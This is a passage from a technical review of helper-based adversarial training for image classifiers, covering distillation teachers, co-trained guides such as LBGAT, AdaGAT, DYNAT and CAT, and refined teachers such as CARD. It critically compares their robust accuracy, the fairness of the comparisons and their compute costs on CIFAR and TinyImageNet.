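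The low-entropy teacher is a WideResNet-70-16 by Gowal and colleagues, with 66.10% robust accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about which network was the high-entropy teacher. A footnote names the LTD WideResNet-34-20, but the list it refers to contains only the LTD WideResNet-34-10. It was probably the larger network, because the five methods average 50.59% here, and in the SAAD paper they averaged 50.60% with the WideResNet-34-20 and 52.05% with the WideResNet-34-10. In either case, the high-entropy teacher was at least eight points less robust than the low-entropy one.

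All these figures describe the end of training, which puts the confident teacher at a disadvantage. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its targets averaged 42.5% and the other teacher's averaged 55.0%, a gap of 12.5 points. Adding back the accuracy lost late in training gives about 49.7% and 55.5% at the best point, a gap of 5.8 points, so early stopping would close more than half the gap. The theorem is about late memorisation, so it explains the part that early stopping removes better than the rest. The rest may come from the information soft labels carry about the wrong classes, since a nearly certain teacher provides little of it.

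Three further experiments by Lee and Chung support the role of unlearnable pictures. In one, the teacher was a ResNet-18 saved at two points in the same training run. The version from the best point reduced overfitting in a new ResNet-18, while the version from the end made it worse. Both versions had the same size, design and data, so only the teacher's own overfitting could have caused the difference.

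Another experiment repeated the test in which unlearnable pictures replace up to 20% of the learnable ones. With a confident teacher, the target became less robust as the share of unlearnable pictures grew, much as it did without a teacher. With an LTD teacher, its robustness stayed stable, even at 20%. Both targets had the same number of learnable pictures, so having fewer of them can't explain the whole decline.

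The last experiment varied the perturbation budget. At 8/255, 5,217 pictures are unlearnable for a ResNet-18, and the best of four teachers produced a target 13.6 points more robust than the worst teacher did. At 2/255, only 38 pictures are unlearnable, and the difference was two points.

### One cause or two?

Lee and Chung describe the lack of transferable examples as a symptom and confident labels on unlearnable pictures as the cause. In both accounts, a confident teacher's soft labels act like hard labels, and the target memorises things that don't help on new pictures. Both measure confidence by the teacher's entropy on pictures attacked to fool the target. The accounts don't independently confirm each other, because the same two researchers produced both and used many of the same teachers.

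They do differ over which pictures matter. With Bartoldson's teacher, about 40,000 training pictures fail the transferability test, while the unlearnable set for a ResNet-18 has 5,217. Even if every unlearnable picture failed the test, the set would make up only 13% of the failures. According to the theorem, confident labels on the other failing pictures are harmless because the target can learn those pictures properly, but SAAD still gives them a low weight.

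One could test which account is right by softening a confident teacher's labels only on the unlearnable set, then only on an equal number of other non-transferable pictures. If the cause given by the theorem is correct, the first change should prevent most of the overfitting and the second should do little. For now, the most plausible reading is that the overfitting has a single cause, overconfident labels on pictures the target can't learn, and that the share of transferable examples roughly indicates how confident the teacher is overall.

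### Can entropy pick a teacher?

Lee and Chung propose choosing the teacher with the highest entropy on unlearnable pictures. Finding the exact set requires training 60 networks, so they instead train one network with plain adversarial training, take its best checkpoint and collect the training pictures it still gets wrong under attack. Each candidate teacher then labels those pictures after a ten-step PGD attack, and the trainer compares the average entropies. This needs only one extra training run, however many candidates there are.

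Across 19 teachers from RobustBench, this entropy had a correlation above 0.9 with the target's final robust accuracy. The result was similar when the reference network was trained with TRADES instead. The teacher's own clean and robust accuracy were poor predictors of the target's robust accuracy.

It is less certain that the rule works for other teachers. The 19 teachers include all 15 from the SAAD paper, so the researchers already knew how most of the 19 performed when they proposed the rule. The correlation comes from CIFAR-10 alone. The rule also needs candidates that are more robust than the target could become by itself, as all of these were, because a network that gave every class 10% on every picture would have the highest possible entropy and teach the target nothing.

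Results on other data sets suggest that a confident teacher isn't always a poor one. The SAAD paper classes a WideResNet-28-10 by Wang and colleagues as an ineffective teacher on TinyImageNet. Yet with this teacher, all six older methods produced targets with 17.73% to 22.52% robust accuracy, compared with 13.33% for TRADES. The teacher had learned from pictures made by a generator trained on the full ImageNet, so its labels may have contained information missing from the target's own training pictures.

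## What does a helper that learns alongside the target add?

A frozen teacher can't adjust its labels during training, even if they are too confident for pictures that the target can't learn. A helper that learns alongside the target can adjust its labels, and it doesn't need to be large or robust at the start.

### LBGAT: a guide that adjusts to the target

LBGAT, the method of Cui and colleagues, starts two networks from random weights and trains them together. The guide sees only unaltered pictures, and the target sees only attacked ones. Their joint loss is

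$$L = \mathrm{MSE}\big(f_t(x+\delta),\, f_g(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(f_g(x),\, y\big)$$

where f_g(x) stands for the guide's output scores on the unaltered picture and f_t(x+δ) for the target's scores on the attacked one, both before the softmax. MSE is the *mean squared error*, the average over all classes of the squared difference between the two scores. In each training step, the trainer runs a ten-step PGD attack against the target, computes both sets of scores and updates both networks.

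Suppose the guide's scores for a picture of a cat are 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 1 for truck, while the target's scores for the attacked version are 2, 1 and 0. The MSE between the two sets of scores is (4 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 1.67. Its gradient is +1.33 on the guide's cat score and −1.33 on the target's, so it pushes the guide's score down and the target's score up equally. The cross-entropy pushes the guide's cat score up, but its gradient is only −0.09 because the guide already gives cat a probability of 91%. If the guide were frozen, training would change only the target's scores.

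The true label affects the target only through the attack and the guide. When Cui and colleagues added a cross-entropy term with the true label to the target's loss, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.55% to 55.50% under a 20-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy was 56.10% when the target matched the guide's probabilities, using the KL divergence, instead of its scores.

The guide also has to be a separate network. In one experiment, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 fell from 27.05% to 24.02% when the guide and the target shared their convolution weights and only their normalisation layers were separate.

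Training a guide takes little extra compute. Each batch requires eleven forward and backward passes through the target, ten for the attack and one for the update, but only one through the guide. If the compute per pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, a ResNet-18 guide adds about 2% to the compute needed to train a WideResNet-34-10.

### More clean accuracy at the same robustness

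Cui and colleagues compared LBGAT with TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10, using a ResNet-18 as the guide. They also tested LBGAT with the TRADES term added, which penalizes inconsistent outputs. The robust accuracies in the table were measured under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 48.11% | 62.37% | 22.24% |
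| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT with TRADES term, weight 6 | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

LBGAT is about as robust as TRADES with its usual weight of 6, but its clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. Lowering the TRADES weight to 1 achieves similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but loses 4.5 points of robust accuracy. So the helper offers a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than adjusting the weight.

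TRADES is a weak baseline on CIFAR-100, though. In the DYNAT paper, Liu and colleagues list a single network trained with AWP at 60.38% clean and 28.86% robust accuracy. LBGAT with the TRADES term has the same clean accuracy and is only half a point more robust. Without that term, LBGAT is 1.8 points less robust than AWP, but its clean accuracy is almost ten points higher.

Cui and colleagues explain the high clean accuracy by arguing that the attack finds the worst picture within the budget, so training that moves this picture into the correct class should move the unaltered picture there too. The argument isn't strict, because PGD maximizes cross-entropy while training lowers the MSE, so the unaltered picture might have the higher MSE. But the guide never has to handle attacks, so its answers can reflect how ordinary pictures of the classes resemble each other.

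### AdaGAT: a stronger pull on the guide

AdaGAT adds one term to the guide's loss:

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_g(x), y\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(f_t(x+\delta), f_g(x)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\overline{f_t(x+\delta)},\, f_g(x)\big)$$

The bar marks a *stop-gradient*. The backward pass treats the target's scores in that term as fixed numbers, so the term updates only the guide. The target's loss is still the shared MSE in the middle.

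The two MSE terms have the same value, so they have the same gradient on the guide. Their combined gradient on the guide is 1 + λ times that of LBGAT's MSE term, or 3.5 times at the recommended λ of 2.5. In the cat example, the gradient on the guide's cat score rises from 1.33 to 4.67, while the gradient on the target's cat score stays at −1.33.

This version of AdaGAT is thus LBGAT with a different weight on the cross-entropy. Dividing the guide's loss by 3.5 gives the original LBGAT loss with a weight of about 0.29, whereas Cui and colleagues set it to 1 in LBGAT. Apart from weight decay, AdaGAT should behave like LBGAT with this lower weight and a guide that learns 3.5 times as fast. LBGAT with a lower weight would be the natural comparison, but Liu and colleagues don't include it in the AdaGAT paper.

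A second version, AdaGAT-RMSE, takes the square root of the added term. The paper's results for a WideResNet-34-10 target are:

| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | TinyImageNet, ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.40% | 25.94% | 5.01% |
| LBGAT | 52.23% | 27.16% | 8.88% |
| AdaGAT-MSE | 53.59% | 27.69% | 9.25% |
| AdaGAT-RMSE | 53.87% | 27.79% | 9.02% |

The better version gains 1.6 points over LBGAT on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on TinyImageNet. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs from different random starts, so it is hard to tell how much of these gains is due to chance.

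The gain also depends on whose LBGAT results one uses. Cui and colleagues measured 52.86% on CIFAR-10, which would cut AdaGAT's lead to one point. On CIFAR-100, their LBGAT with the TRADES term reached 29.34%, about 1.5 points above the best AdaGAT result.

The TinyImageNet results are even harder to compare. Cui and colleagues reported accuracies of 14.00% for LBGAT and 13.48% for TRADES under twenty steps of PGD. These are well above the accuracies in the AdaGAT table, which were measured under only ten steps. One likely reason is that Cui and colleagues shrank the 64-by-64 pictures to 32 by 32, while Liu and colleagues cropped them to that size, which removes three quarters of each picture.

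Liu and colleagues also tested four values of λ on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.50% at 1, 53.71% at 2, 53.59% at 2.5 and 53.49% at 3. The value of 2 was therefore slightly better than 2.5, which they describe as the best under every attack. The last three results are so close that the exact choice among them hardly seems to matter.

### Does a less accurate guide make a better one?

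AdaGAT is based on the observation that the target became more robust in runs where the guide had lower clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that "an appropriately low accuracy" of the guide contributes to the target's robustness. They add that too large a λ lowers the guide's accuracy too far and makes its guidance unreliable.

But the stronger pull could cause both effects. It moves the guide's scores on unaltered pictures towards the target's scores on attacked ones. The target often gets those wrong, so the guide becomes less accurate too. The target also needs to change less to match the guide. In that case, the guide's lower accuracy would be a side effect of closer alignment and wouldn't help the target by itself.

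The harm from a very large λ also fits this explanation, because a helper that copied the target exactly would teach it nothing new.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by lowering the guide's accuracy without changing the pull, for instance by giving the guide wrong labels for a few per cent of the pictures. The target should become more robust if low accuracy is useful in itself, but its robustness should stay the same or fall if only alignment matters.

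Alignment might help by making the guide less confident. Lee and Chung found that a frozen teacher causes robust overfitting when it is confident about pictures that the target can't learn. A guide that learns from the target's scores under attack should lose confidence on those pictures, because the target's scores for the correct class stay low. This is a plausible guess that would be easy to check, but none of the guide papers reports how confident the guide is.

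### What the square root changes

Liu and colleagues prefer the *root mean squared error* (RMSE) because the square root enlarges errors smaller than one, which they expect to make training more sensitive to small differences. For the value of the loss this is correct. If the MSE is 0.49, its root is 0.7. Training depends on the gradient, however, and by the chain rule the gradient of the RMSE on the guide's score for class k is

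$$\frac{\partial \sqrt{M}}{\partial g_k} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial g_k}$$

where M is the MSE. The factor 1/(2√M) exceeds 1 only if M is below 0.25, which means that the two networks' scores typically differ by less than half a point. At an MSE of 0.49 the factor is 0.71, so the RMSE gives a weaker pull there even though its value is larger.

The next table shows the total pull on the guide at a λ of 2.5, as a multiple of the pull in LBGAT.

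| MSE between the scores | Factor from the square root | AdaGAT-MSE | AdaGAT-RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.25 |

In the cat example, where the MSE is 1.67, the RMSE version pulls the guide only about twice as hard as LBGAT does. Liu and colleagues don't report the MSE during training, so we can't tell from their results whether the square root strengthened or weakened the pull.

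Either way, the effect on accuracy is small enough that it could easily be chance. Under AutoAttack, the RMSE version is 0.3 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points ahead on CIFAR-100. Under PGD on TinyImageNet, it is 0.2 points behind.

### DYNAT: the guide's top class as the label

DYNAT also trains a guide on unaltered pictures, but the target learns only the guide's most probable class, so the target's loss can't change the guide. Liu and colleagues expected the guide's labels to reduce overfitting because they start out unreliable and improve as the guide learns. They also proposed a training attack that moves the target's answer away from the guide's label instead of the true one.

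Their results on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 guide and a WideResNet-34-10 target, include some that don't favour guides:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no guide | 85.72% | 53.40% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.20% |
| DYNAT | 89.16% | 49.20% |
| DYNAT with AWP | 90.27% | 52.10% |
| DYNAT with AWP and a TRADES term | 88.41% | 54.10% |
| DYNAT with AWP, a TRADES term and the new attack | 86.21% | 55.30% |

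Both guide methods have higher clean accuracy than TRADES but lower robust accuracy when used alone. DYNAT is more than four points less robust than TRADES. The best variant is six points more robust than plain DYNAT, and most of that gain comes from single-model methods. AWP adds 2.9 points, the TRADES term 2.0 and the new attack 1.2. The last two steps also lower clean accuracy by about four points in total, so the most robust variant has less than half a point more clean accuracy than TRADES.

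With the same two architectures, LBGAT is three points more robust than DYNAT. DYNAT has neither soft outputs nor feedback to the guide, so this result fits the idea that these features are useful. But the two methods also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either feature.

It is less clear why DYNAT differs so much from plain adversarial training. Liu and colleagues say that the guide's labels approach the true ones, so the two methods should be nearly the same later in training. Yet DYNAT's clean accuracy is four points higher and its robust accuracy is 2.5 points lower. The figures for plain adversarial training probably come from another research group's run, so different training settings could explain part of the gap. Running the DYNAT code with the true labels in place of the guide's would show whether they do.

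The paper also reports that repeated runs gave identical results, down to the loss values, and concludes that this rules out randomness. Identical losses suggest that every run used the same random seed. The repeats show that the code is reproducible, but a different seed could still change the accuracy.

DYNAT does better when added to a weak method. Without a guide, a ResNet-18 trained with MAIL, the repaired version of GAIRAT, reaches 44.22% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a WideResNet-34-10 as the guide, it reaches 49.00%, and with the new attack, 49.90%. That is 1.5 points more than MART, the best of the older single-model losses in that table. However, a variant of MAIL that uses the mean squared error already reaches 48.90%, so most of the gain may not come from the guide's class labels.

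On CIFAR-100, the best DYNAT variant is 0.84 points more robust than AWP under AutoAttack and 0.37 points more robust than LBGAT. Its clean accuracy, 58.87%, is one to two points lower than theirs.

### Two targets that teach each other

The second network can also be a target itself. *CAT* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) trained two targets at once with different single-model methods. A ResNet-18 from plain adversarial training and one from TRADES have similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 but give different answers on 22.5% of the test pictures, which suggested that each network might learn something from the other.

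For a network f with a partner g, the loss is

$$L_f = \alpha\, L_{\text{own}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'_f),\, \overline{g(x'_f)}\big)$$

where x′_f is a picture altered to fool f, L_own is the loss of f's usual training method, and the bar again marks a stop-gradient. The partner has the same kind of loss, with pictures altered to fool g. Each network thus learns how the other one answers its own adversarial examples. No gradient passes directly from one network's loss to the other, but both keep adapting because each continually learns from the other's latest answers.

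With an α of 0.05, the true labels receive 5% of the weight and the partner's answers receive 95%. Training collapses when α is zero. The matching term alone doesn't require the networks to classify correctly, since they agree perfectly if both give the same single answer for every picture.

The main version pairs TRADES with *adversarial logit pairing* (ALP), which penalises differences between a network's scores on the altered and unaltered picture. With two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the results were:

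| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, best point | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.82% | 47.55% | 41.57% |
| ALP alone | 83.85% | 48.48% | 42.62% |
| TRADES alone | 83.17% | 49.21% | 47.03% |
| CAT, first network | 83.91% | 51.02% | 49.31% |
| CAT, second network | 84.75% | 50.85% | 49.64% |

At their peaks, both networks are over 1.5 points more robust than TRADES, and they lose slightly less robustness late in training. Adding a third network that uses plain adversarial training raises the best result to 51.74%.

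Liu and colleagues argue that pairing two training methods works better when their networks disagree more. Under PGD, robustness did rise with disagreement across the three pairings they tried. Under AutoAttack, however, pairing TRADES with ALP (which disagree on 21.1% of pictures) did slightly better than pairing plain adversarial training with TRADES (22.5%). Pairing two TRADES networks also improved robustness, but by less than pairing different methods, so some of the gain may come just from learning another network's soft labels, as in self-distillation.

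When CAT trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10 together from scratch, the ResNet-18 reached 84.39% clean accuracy and 51.72% under AutoAttack. RSLAD, a distillation method, gave 83.38% and 51.49% with an already trained WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher. A large partner that is still learning can evidently be as useful as a trained teacher. Liu and colleagues used the test set to choose CAT's best point in training, which slightly favours their method, so its small lead is weak evidence that it is better than RSLAD.

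For large targets, the gain over the best single-model method is mostly in clean accuracy. Two WideResNet-34-10s trained with CAT and AWP reached 56.43% and 56.61% under AutoAttack, compared with the 56.17% that Wu and colleagues reached with one network, TRADES and AWP. Their clean accuracies were 86.74% and 87.01%, compared with 85.36% for the single network. CAT also requires training two large networks, while a guide adds little computation to training one.

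### A helper that chooses the attacks

LAS-AT, by Jia and colleagues, keeps the true labels. Its helper chooses the attack on each picture and strengthens the attacks as the target improves.

Liu and colleagues' CAT paper lists LAS-AT at 86.23% clean accuracy and 53.58% accuracy under AutoAttack on a WideResNet-34-10. Plain adversarial training reaches 51.69% under AutoAttack in Jia and colleagues' own comparison, so the helper adds almost two points. Adding the helper to AWP raises robust accuracy by 1.6 points, which suggests the helper does something AWP doesn't.

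The AdaGAT paper describes LAS-AT but leaves it out of the results table. AdaGAT's best result is 0.3 points higher than LAS-AT alone and 1.7 points lower than LAS-AT with AWP. A helper that provides soft labels therefore has no clear advantage over one that only adjusts the attack.

### Teachers that keep learning

The methods so far start with untrained helpers. Distillation researchers have also tried to fix the problem by starting with a teacher and letting it adapt to its student.

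PeerAiD, from Jung and colleagues, trains a peer network on adversarial examples aimed at the target, so the peer specialises in labelling those examples. It doesn't need to resist attacks aimed at itself. Li and colleagues reproduced the method on CIFAR-10 to compare it with CARD. In two sets of runs, a ResNet-18 trained with PeerAiD reached 49.56% and 50.25% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is 1.5 to 2.2 points more than plain adversarial training, but about two points less than AdaAD, which uses a frozen teacher.

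PeerAiD did better on CIFAR-100. With a MobileNet-V2 target, it reached 26.92%, compared with 25.55% for AdaAD and 23.25% for plain adversarial training. With a ResNet-18 target, it was about level with AdaAD. These results come from a rival method's paper, so they may not show PeerAiD at its best.

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *CIARD*, use an ordinary teacher for unaltered pictures and a robust one for attacked pictures. The target's loss is

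$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x), T_c(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'), T_r(x')\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'), T_c(x')\big)$$

where S is the target, T_c the ordinary teacher and T_r the robust one. The last term has a minus sign, so it pushes the target away from the ordinary teacher's answers. It applies only to attacked pictures that this teacher gets wrong. If the attack makes the ordinary teacher mistake a cat for a dog, for example, the term discourages the target from making the same mistake.

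Both teachers are frozen for the first 50 of 300 passes. After that, the robust teacher also trains on the target's current adversarial examples with their true labels. This is meant to stop its accuracy from falling as those examples change.

Lu and colleagues report that CIARD gives average gains of 3.53% in robustness across several attacks and 5.87% in clean accuracy. Its advantage over B-MTARD, an earlier method with two teachers, is much smaller on CIFAR-10. A MobileNet-V2 trained with CIARD has 89.51% clean accuracy and 59.10% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 89.09% and 58.79% for B-MTARD. FGSM is a weak attack, so this comparison can't establish a gain under AutoAttack.

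### CARD: refining the teacher after the first round

CARD, the method of Li and colleagues, refines the teacher once the target has finished a first round of distillation. The teacher trains for 20 passes with two kinds of feedback from the frozen target:

- On an unaltered picture, the teacher learns to match the target's answer to an easier version of it. To make the picture easier, the trainer runs an attack in reverse and searches for the small change that most reduces the target's error.
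- On an attacked picture, the teacher learns to match the target's answer to the unaltered one. The attack looks for the change that moves the teacher's answer furthest from that answer.

The target then trains with the refined teacher for another 30 passes.

It may seem risky for a strong network to learn from a weaker one. Li and colleagues prove that it does no harm when the two agree closely enough. Let m be the target's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for a wrong one, and let q and p be the target's and the teacher's probabilities. If m is positive and

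$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) < \frac{m^2}{2},$$

then the teacher also ranks the correct class first. With target probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, m is 0.3 and the divergence must be below 0.045. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small keeps every probability within m/2 of the target's, so no wrong class can overtake the correct one. The theorem covers only pictures for which the target's feedback is correct. It doesn't show that the teacher will improve, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

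They applied one round of CARD to AdaAD alone and to AdaAD with IGDM, which also matches how the teacher's output changes with its input. All accuracies below are under AutoAttack.

| Data set and teacher | Target | AdaAD | AdaAD with CARD | AdaAD and IGDM | AdaAD and IGDM with CARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-18 | 51.90% | 52.26% | 52.75% | 52.92% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 49.57% | 50.36% | 50.20% | 50.69% |
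| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-18 | 52.02% | 52.22% | 52.65% | 53.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 49.95% | 50.02% | 50.34% | 50.37% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-18 | 27.80% | 28.19% | 28.17% | 29.00% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 25.55% | 26.40% | 27.44% | 27.74% |

All twelve comparisons favour CARD, so the effect is probably real, but the average gain is only 0.4 points. A second round of refinement added almost nothing.

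Some of this gain comes from the extra training. Li and colleagues continued training a MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-100 with the original teacher, and its robust accuracy rose from 25.55% to 26.15%. With the refined teacher, it reached 26.40%. Longer training accounts for 0.60 of the 0.85 points, and the refined teacher for 0.25. The choice of teacher affected clean accuracy more, which was 57.09% with the original teacher and 58.24% with the refined one. For a ResNet-18, longer training added 0.12 points of robust accuracy and the refined teacher another 0.27.

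Li and colleagues also trained the teacher and the MobileNet-V2 at the same time. Robust accuracy was 26.30%, almost the same as with separate stages, but clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. At least in this experiment, adapting the teacher during the target's training rather than between rounds made little difference to robustness.

The kind of label used to refine the teacher mattered much more. When the teacher learned from the true labels alone, the ResNet-18 it then taught on CIFAR-100 had only 23.64% robust accuracy, over four points less than with the original teacher. Its clean accuracy rose to 61.85%. The drop in robustness fits Lee and Chung's finding that overconfident teachers make targets less robust, since training on hard labels such as these tends to make a network more confident. The drop is also a reason for caution about CIARD, whose robust teacher continues to train on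 true labels, though on images altered to fool the target rather than the teacher.

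## Which family suits a given size, data set and budget?

CARD's average gain of 0.4 points is small compared with the effect of training settings unrelated to helpers, such as weight averaging. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 with six distillation methods and the same overconfident teacher, with and without averaging the target's weights. Averaging raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.9 to 6.0 points, depending on the method. If a paper averages weights only for its own method, almost any family could look best.

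### What a fair comparison holds equal

To compare the families fairly, researchers need to use the same target network, the same pictures (including any that only the teacher saw), the same number of passes through the data and the same test attack. They also need one policy on weight averaging, one rule for choosing the best point in training, and several random starts per method. The papers that introduced RSLAD, AdaAD and SAAD meet only some of these conditions:

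| Condition | RSLAD paper | AdaAD paper | SAAD paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target network | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Pictures, including the teacher's | Probably equal on CIFAR-10 | Probably equal | Unequal, since many teachers had extra pictures |
| Passes | Equal only in an appendix | 110 for plain training, 200 for the rest | 200 for all |
| Weight averaging | None mentioned | None mentioned | Equal only among distillation methods |
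| Point in training | Best and last | Best under PGD | Probably last |
| Test attack | AutoAttack | AutoAttack | AutoAttack |
| Random starts | No repeats reported | No repeats reported | Three |

The number of training passes matters, because RSLAD had three times as many as TRADES in its main comparison. When Zi and colleagues gave every method 300 passes on a ResNet-18, ARD and IAD were at most 0.2 points ahead of TRADES, and only RSLAD kept a real lead.

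Comparing methods at equal numbers of passes can also be unfair, because the longer run lowered the best result of plain adversarial training from 45.83% to 44.73%. It would be better to set the same compute limit for every method and choose the schedule that suits each within it.

In the SAAD paper, three TRADES runs on a ResNet-18 averaged 46.46% with a standard deviation of 0.57 points. Two such runs would typically differ by about 0.6 points by chance, so a half-point lead in a single run is weak evidence that one method is better.

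AdaGAT's results are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues used the same settings for AdaGAT and LBGAT, but they probably took the results for several other methods from an older paper, so differences in settings could explain part of the gaps between AdaGAT and those methods.

### The best results for a ResNet-18

The table shows the best documented CIFAR-10 result for each family. No experiment compares the best method from each family under equal conditions, so the table can't show how much the helper contributed.

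| Family | Method | Extra pictures | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model | Best RobustBench entry without extra data | None | 52.48% |
| Distillation | AdaAD with the LTD WideResNet-34-20 | None listed | 54.23% |
| Adaptive, starting from a robust teacher | CARD with AdaAD and IGDM | None listed | 53.10% |
| Adaptive, starting from scratch | CAT with three networks | None | 51.74% |
| Single-model | Gowal's network, 100 million generated pictures | Target trained on them | 58.50% |
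| Distillation | AdaAD and IGDM with Rebuffi's WideResNet-70-16 | Only the teacher trained on them | 52.28% |
| Adaptive | No comparable result | – | – |

The 52.48%, cited by Huang and colleagues, belongs in the single-model row only if that network had no helper.

AdaAD's 54.23%, which Huang and colleagues describe as "top-rank performance" on RobustBench, ranks first only among ResNet-18s without extra data, by their own account. They trained the target on CIFAR-10, and RobustBench lists no generated pictures for the teacher, so both networks probably learned only from the original 50,000 pictures.

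That score depends on an unusually large training budget of 32/255, which added 2.9 points. With the normal budget of 8/255, the same target and teacher reached 51.37%, below the 52.48% on RobustBench. If the attack kept its usual ten steps of 2/255 and started close to the original picture, it could change each pixel value by at most 20/255. It would then never reach the 32/255 limit, and the benefit would come from removing the tighter limit of 8/255.

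The SAAD paper reports a lower score for AdaAD, 52.43%, but that score comes from a training budget of 8/255, so it doesn't contradict this one. It is a point higher than Huang and colleagues' own result at that budget.

With extra images, training alone is clearly ahead. Gowal's small network has slightly more parameters than a standard ResNet-18 (12.6 million versus 11.2 million), but that difference can't plausibly explain a lead of more than four points.

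A teacher seems to pass on only part of what it learned from generated pictures. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 56.66% robust accuracy by training a network about the size of a ResNet-18 directly on a million generated pictures. When their much larger network taught a ResNet-18 that saw only the original pictures, the best result was 52.28%. Sehwag's ResNet-18, which also learned from generated data, was far more robust than any target it taught. The training settings differ in these comparisons, but the gaps are large. If generated pictures are available, it is better to train the target on them directly.

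A robust teacher might still help a target that trains on generated pictures, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Lee and Chung tested this combination.

### Does the gain depend on size and data?

The AdaAD paper allows a closer comparison of TRADES and distillation, on two small networks and two data sets. It trains both methods for 200 passes over the data with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and selects the best checkpoint by the same rule. The distillation method is AdaAD combined with IAD, with LTD networks as teachers.

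| Data set and target | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | Distillation, clean | Distillation, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.00% | 49.21% | 85.04% | 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 79.80% | 45.67% | 84.63% | 49.29% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 57.82% | 25.02% | 62.49% | 27.98% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 | 53.05% | 21.82% | 61.24% | 26.43% |

Distillation improves both robust and clean accuracy in all four cases. The smallest network gains the most on the data set with the fewest pictures per class, with increases of 4.6 points in robust accuracy and 8.2 points in clean accuracy. This fits the idea that a teacher helps most when a network is small and the labels carry little information, though four single runs can't establish a trend.

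The baseline is also weaker than the best single-model recipe. In the ADR paper, a ResNet-18 trained with self-generated soft labels, weight averaging and AWP reached 51.18% on CIFAR-10. Compared with that result, distillation's lead on CIFAR-10 would be 1.8 points instead of 3.8.

The choice of teacher matters even within this paper. With the less robust WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher, the same method gave MobileNet-V2 only 46.03% on CIFAR-10, barely more than TRADES.

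### The best results for a WideResNet-34-10

For a network four times as large, the best results without extra pictures are very close:

| Family | Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model | TRADES with AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Distillation | LTD | 85.21% | 56.94% |
| Adaptive, large partner | CAT with AWP | 87.01% | 56.61% |
| Adaptive, small guide | DYNAT with AWP, a TRADES term and its own attack | 86.21% | 55.30% |

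The first three differ by less than 0.8 points, which is too little to rank families using results from different papers. The LTD network also worked very well as a teacher for a ResNet-18. CAT has the highest clean accuracy, but it requires training two large networks.

Extra images make far more difference than any helper. A WideResNet-28-10, with about a fifth fewer parameters, reached 67.31% using 20 million generated images and no robust teacher.

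### What a helper costs

The computation a helper adds depends on its size and how often training runs it. Suppose one forward and backward pass of the target on a batch takes 1 unit of computation. A backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass, so a forward pass alone takes about a third of a unit. If the teacher needs ten times as much computation as the target, it takes 10 units for both passes and about 3.3 for a forward pass.

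With a ten-step attack, every method needs 11 units of compute for the target (ten for the attack and one for the weight update). RSLAD adds one forward pass of the teacher on the unaltered picture. AdaAD sends gradients through the teacher at each attack step, then runs it forward once more for the loss. A guide that needs a quarter of the target's compute adds 0.25 units.

| Helper | Target's passes | Helper's passes | Total per batch | Compared with no helper |
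|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Teacher queried once (RSLAD) | 11 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 1.3 |
| Teacher in every attack step (AdaAD) | 11 | 103.3 | 114.3 | 10.4 |
| Small guide | 11 | 0.25 | 11.25 | 1.02 |

A loss term for the unaltered picture, as in TRADES and the full version of RSLAD, adds roughly one more unit. AdaGAT's extra term adds almost nothing, because it reuses scores the two networks have already computed.

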